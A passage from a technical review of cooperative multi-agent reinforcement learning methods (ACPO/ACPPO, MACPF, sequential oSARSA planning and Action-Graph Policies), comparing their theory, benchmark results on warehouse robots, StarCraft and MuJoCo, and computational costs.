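The sum runs over the agents, and E averages over the situations the team reaches, with later ones discounted. The gradient of log πᵢ points in the direction that makes the list φᵢ more likely, and Qᵢ is the return that follows from choosing that list. The proof applies the standard policy-gradient theorem to the series of small steps and then groups the terms by agent. The factor in front corrects for the delay of rewards within each time step and doesn't affect the gradient's direction.

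Unlike HAPPO's agents, ACPO's can therefore all update at once, and together their updates make one gradient step for the whole team.

A correct gradient step can still lead to a poor equilibrium. In the three-action game, suppose agent 1 gradually moves its probability from A to C, and agent 2 always plays the best response to its belief.

| Probability that agent 1 plays C instead of A | Agent 2's best reply | Expected reward |
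|---|---|---|
| 0% | A | 5 |
| 20% | A | 0 |
| 40% | C | −4 |
| 60% | C | 4 |
| 80% | C | 12 |
| 100% | C | 20 |

The reward falls before it rises, so a method that improves the reward in small steps stays at 5. Policy iteration reaches 20 because it compares the two ends directly. The guarantee of a team optimum from any starting point therefore applies to exact policy iteration, not to gradient learning.

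### What the exact guarantee costs

*ACPO* proves that an agent always has a single action at least as good as any random mixture of actions, provided that its successors reply as well as possible. In the table above, for example, no mixture of A and C earns more than 20. Policy iteration over beliefs therefore doesn't need an infinite table, even though probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1.

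The exact method can therefore store values only for beliefs in which every predecessor's action is certain. That leaves one entry for each combination of earlier actions, as in the full action tree. The table still grows exponentially with the number of predecessors, even though using beliefs removes the need for messages.

The practical version, ACPPO, replaces the table with neural networks and trains with PPO. PPO compares the old and new probabilities of an action, which doesn't work when the "action" is itself a list of probabilities. ACPPO therefore reinforces the actions the agents sampled and treats their beliefs as fixed inputs. This omits the part of the gradient that reflects how a change in one agent's policy would change its successors' responses. An appendix to *ACPO* derives the missing term and shows that the simplification is exact only for the last agent, which has no successors.

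### Warehouse robots, StarCraft and MuJoCo

The main tests used Multi-Robot Warehouse with 2, 4, 8 or 12 robots in two layouts, "small" and the more crowded "tiny", with ten runs per method. ACPPO delivered more shelves than MAPPO, HAPPO and HATRPO in all eight tasks. Its lead grew with the number of robots and was largest with 12 robots in the tiny layout. QMIX learned nothing useful in these tasks.

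In SMACv2, ACPPO did better than MAPPO in four of five scenarios, but QMIX did best in both scenarios where the team controls Zerg units. The table shows average returns over five runs.

| | VDN | QMIX | HAPPO | MAPPO | ACPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 16.20 | 16.53 | 15.93 | 17.03 | 16.98 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 11.77 | 14.33 | 11.81 | 11.84 | 12.82 |
| Protoss, 10 against 11 | 14.74 | 14.53 | 13.39 | 14.57 | 15.23 |
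| Terran, 10 against 11 | 11.59 | 13.50 | 10.57 | 12.03 | 13.98 |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 13.38 | 14.61 | 10.77 | 12.48 | 13.52 |

QMIX averages 14.7 over the five scenarios, ACPPO 14.5 and MAPPO 13.6. Several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In the Terran scenario, for example, ACPPO leads QMIX by 0.48, but the standard error of ACPPO's average is 1.43. In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, ACPPO matches or beats the other PPO-style methods on all five tasks.

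*ACPO* also tested agents that received the beliefs but used MAPPO's ordinary advantages, to find out whether the extra inputs explained these results. In four warehouse tasks, these agents did about as well as MAPPO, so the improvement comes from how ACPPO calculates advantages.

The reason this calculation helps is less clear. ACPPO estimates an agent's advantage by adding up prediction errors along the chain, with smaller weights for later ones. For every agent before the last, the error is

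γ^(1/n) · Vᵢ₊₁(s, φ₁, …, φᵢ) − Vᵢ(s, φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁)

*ACPO* describes this error as the effect of agent i's action on the next agent's value, but the error can't show whether the action was good, because φᵢ is the same whichever action the agent draws from it. Only the reward and the next state, which enter at the end of the chain, can show that.

The chain may instead help by changing how much later rewards count in the advantage estimates. PPO methods usually multiply the weight of each successive prediction error by a factor λ, often 0.95, as well as by the discount. If ACPPO applied 0.95 at every link, the factor for a whole time step with 12 robots would be 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54. The tests don't separate this effect from the others.

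### Forward passes instead of messages

To calculate its belief, agent i has to run its predecessors' policies, which takes i − 1 passes through a network. For the whole team this adds n(n − 1)/2 passes per time step, which is 1 for two agents, 66 for 12 and 4,950 for 100. The last agent has to make its passes in order, because each one needs the results of those before it. The team therefore still has the delay of choosing in order, even though the agents don't send messages.

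*ACPO* describes its training time as comparable to MAPPO's, based on a five-million-step test. The training times it lists for the warehouse experiments, in hours on one graphics card, differ more.

| | 2 robots | 4 robots | 8 robots | 12 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPPO | 14 | 19 | 20 | 23 |
| MAPPO | 4 | 6 | 13 | 16 |
| HAPPO | 16 | 32 | 66 | 82 |
| HATRPO | 18 | 30 | 59 | 90 |

ACPPO took 3.5 times as long as MAPPO with two robots but only 1.4 times as long with 12. The quadratic growth was therefore not a serious problem at this size. For larger teams, *ACPO* suggests training one network to predict all the predecessors' probabilities at once.

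### Seeing earlier actions only during training

If agents can share their choices while they train, they can learn a sequential policy and an independent one together. *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution* (Wang, Ye and Lu, 2022) introduces a version of this called multi-agent conditional policy factorization (MACPF). Each agent has an independent policy and a correction that depends on its predecessors' actions. Adding the correction to the independent policy's scores gives a sequential policy, which collects all the training data. After training, the agents drop the corrections and act independently.

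Wang and colleagues prove that in a fully observed task, for every sequential policy there is an independent policy with the same expected return. MACPF's independent policies learn from the same data as the sequential policy, but use their own value estimates instead of imitating it. The theorem shows that a suitable independent policy exists, but not that this training will find it.

In a two-agent game with four actions each and two equally good optima, MACPF's independent policies found an optimum in all five runs. QPLEX did so in three runs, FOP (the method that MACPF extends) in two and QTRAN in one, while QMIX and MAPPO never did. MACPF matched or beat the best alternative on 16 of 18 StarCraft maps. On the corridor map, it won almost 70% of battles, while the other value-factorisation methods learned nothing useful. However, the independent PPO policies of Fu and colleagues won every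 battle on that map.

MACPF's sequential and independent policies performed about equally well throughout training on the four maps where Wang and colleagues compared them. A version that never learned a sequential policy did worse on all four, so seeing earlier choices during training helped even though the agents later acted without them. ACPO's agents don't need to see earlier choices, because they act separately during training too. That could matter for a fleet of vehicles that learns on the road instead of in a simulator.

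### When agents see different things

An agent can't calculate its predecessors' action probabilities exactly if they depend on observations it doesn't have. In these tasks, each ACPPO agent trains a second network to predict the probabilities from its own history, learning from the correct probabilities, which are available during training. The warehouse and StarCraft experiments both used predicted probabilities, so the exact theory doesn't apply to them.

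Suppose agents 1 and 2 can see a coin on a table, but agent 3 can't. The first two always name the side that faces up. Agent 3's best prediction for each of them is heads with probability 1/2 and tails with probability 1/2. Multiplying these predictions gives a probability of 1/2 that agents 1 and 2 name different sides, which never happens. When observations are private, a separate probability distribution for each predecessor can therefore miss the correlation between their actions.

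Peralez and colleagues track such connections by planning centrally before the agents start. Their planner has a model of the task and stores an occupancy state, which gives the probability of every combination of hidden state and agents' histories under the decision rules chosen so far. In the coin example, the occupancy state reflects that agents 1 and 2 always see the same side. The planner can calculate it without observing anything.

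Choosing one agent's decision rule at a time makes each choice much easier. If the other agents' rules and the plan for later steps are fixed, the agent's best action after one history doesn't depend on what it would do after another. An agent with eight possible histories and five actions then needs only 40 comparisons to find the best of its 390,625 possible rules. When the planner chooses two agents' rules together, the best action after each history depends on the partner's whole rule, so the planner can't choose the action for each history separately.

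The planner repeats these comparisons for every plan it has stored for the later choices. Planning in order removes the search over joint decision rules, and the computation for one update is polynomial in the number of stored plans and the size of the occupancy state. But the occupancy state still grows exponentially with time, as the number of possible histories does. If two agents have two actions and two observations each, each agent has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories after five steps, and together they have 1,048,576 joint histories.

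### Planning one rule at a time

To test this, Peralez and colleagues ran two versions of the planning algorithm oSARSA. One chose each agent's rule in turn, and the other used a commercial optimisation program to choose all the rules at once. Each had one hour on a single processor core, and the results are the best of three runs.

| Task | Agents | Steps | One rule at a time | All rules together | Independent Q-learning |
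|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 2 | 100 | 2,366.21 | 1,895.16 | 560.16 |
| Mars | 2 | 100 | 255.18 | out of time | 124.73 |
| Recycling | 4 | 10 | 108.92 | 105.96 | 55.49 |
| Recycling | 7 | 10 | 185.50 | out of time | 91.07 |
| Tiger | 5 | 10 | 2.41 | out of time | −131.91 |

Choosing one rule at a time matched or beat choosing them together in every test. With seven recycling robots, the version that chose all rules together ran out of time even when planning only two steps.

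Some of the plans for larger teams are probably far from optimal. In the tiger task, agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors and then try to open the other, and the task resets once a door opens. For five agents, the planner found a four-step plan worth 3.84. Following that plan twice should earn roughly 7.7 over eight steps, but the best eight-step plan it found was worth −5.43. Planning in order provably doesn't exclude the optimum, and oSARSA approaches it given enough time, but an hour was apparently too short here.

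### What agents share in Action-Graph Policies

Action-Graph Policies (AGP), from Gupta and colleagues, also let agents act at the same time without seeing one another's choices. But AGP's agents exchange information just before they act, which ACPO's agents do not.

AGP creates a node for each action available to each agent and combines it with that agent's private observation. Attention layers then pass information between all the nodes. Each agent summarises the results for its own actions and uses the summary to choose one. The agents share information about what they observe, but not the actions they choose. Gupta and colleagues call this a minimal relaxation of decentralised execution and compare it to DCG, whose agents also exchange messages while acting.

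This sharing probably explains much of AGP's success in their main test. Six agents each see a private number between 0 and 1, and the two with the highest numbers must act while the others hold back. If each agent acts when its number is above 2/3, the probability that exactly two act is

15 · (1/3)² · (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.329

Gupta and colleagues treat this as the limit for independent policies. AGP succeeded 95.7% of the time, while the other methods ranged from 23.2% (QMIX) to 45.0% (DCG). The paper's summary gives 10 to 25% for the other methods, which overstates the gap here. In a version with an extra penalty when agents with similar numbers both act, AGP succeeded about 96% of the time and the other methods did worse than before.

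If every agent knew all six numbers, each could check whether its own was among the top two, and the team would succeed every time, even if the agents chose their actions independently. The test therefore shows the value of sharing observations more clearly than the value of connecting actions. DCG's 45% is also less surprising than it looks, because the limit of 0.329 doesn't apply to agents that exchange messages.

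Two further tests removed parts of the method, one the links between agents and the other the whole graph, and performance collapsed in both. But both changes also stopped the agents from learning one another's numbers, so a fairer comparison would give independent policies all six numbers and no action graph.

The proof that AGP can express more than independent policies has a similar problem. One of its examples requires exactly one agent to act, with each agent equally likely to do so. Gupta and colleagues assume that the graph can randomly choose an agent and share that choice with the others. But the network they describe always gives the same output for the same observations, and the observations in this example never change. The agents would therefore draw their actions independently, and sometimes none or several would act. A shared random signal would fix this, but AGP as described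 doesn't have one. AGP can still do more than policies limited to private observations, because its agents share their observations.

AGP also had the highest final return, averaged over five runs, in six tasks where agents move in two dimensions. In one of them, Speaker-Listener, the speaker alone knows the target and must learn to describe it to the listener. AGP's graph gives the listener a second way to get this information, so the task is easier for AGP than for methods without such a link.

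AGP needs no agent order, and its computation can run in parallel. Ten agents with five actions each have 50 nodes, so each attention layer compares 2,500 pairs of nodes. With 100 agents, it compares 250,000. This growth is quadratic, as in ACPO, but no agent has to work through its predecessors' policies one by one. However, AGP's agents need a working connection at every time step, while ACPO's agents need only a shared view of the state and up-to-date copies of one another's policies.
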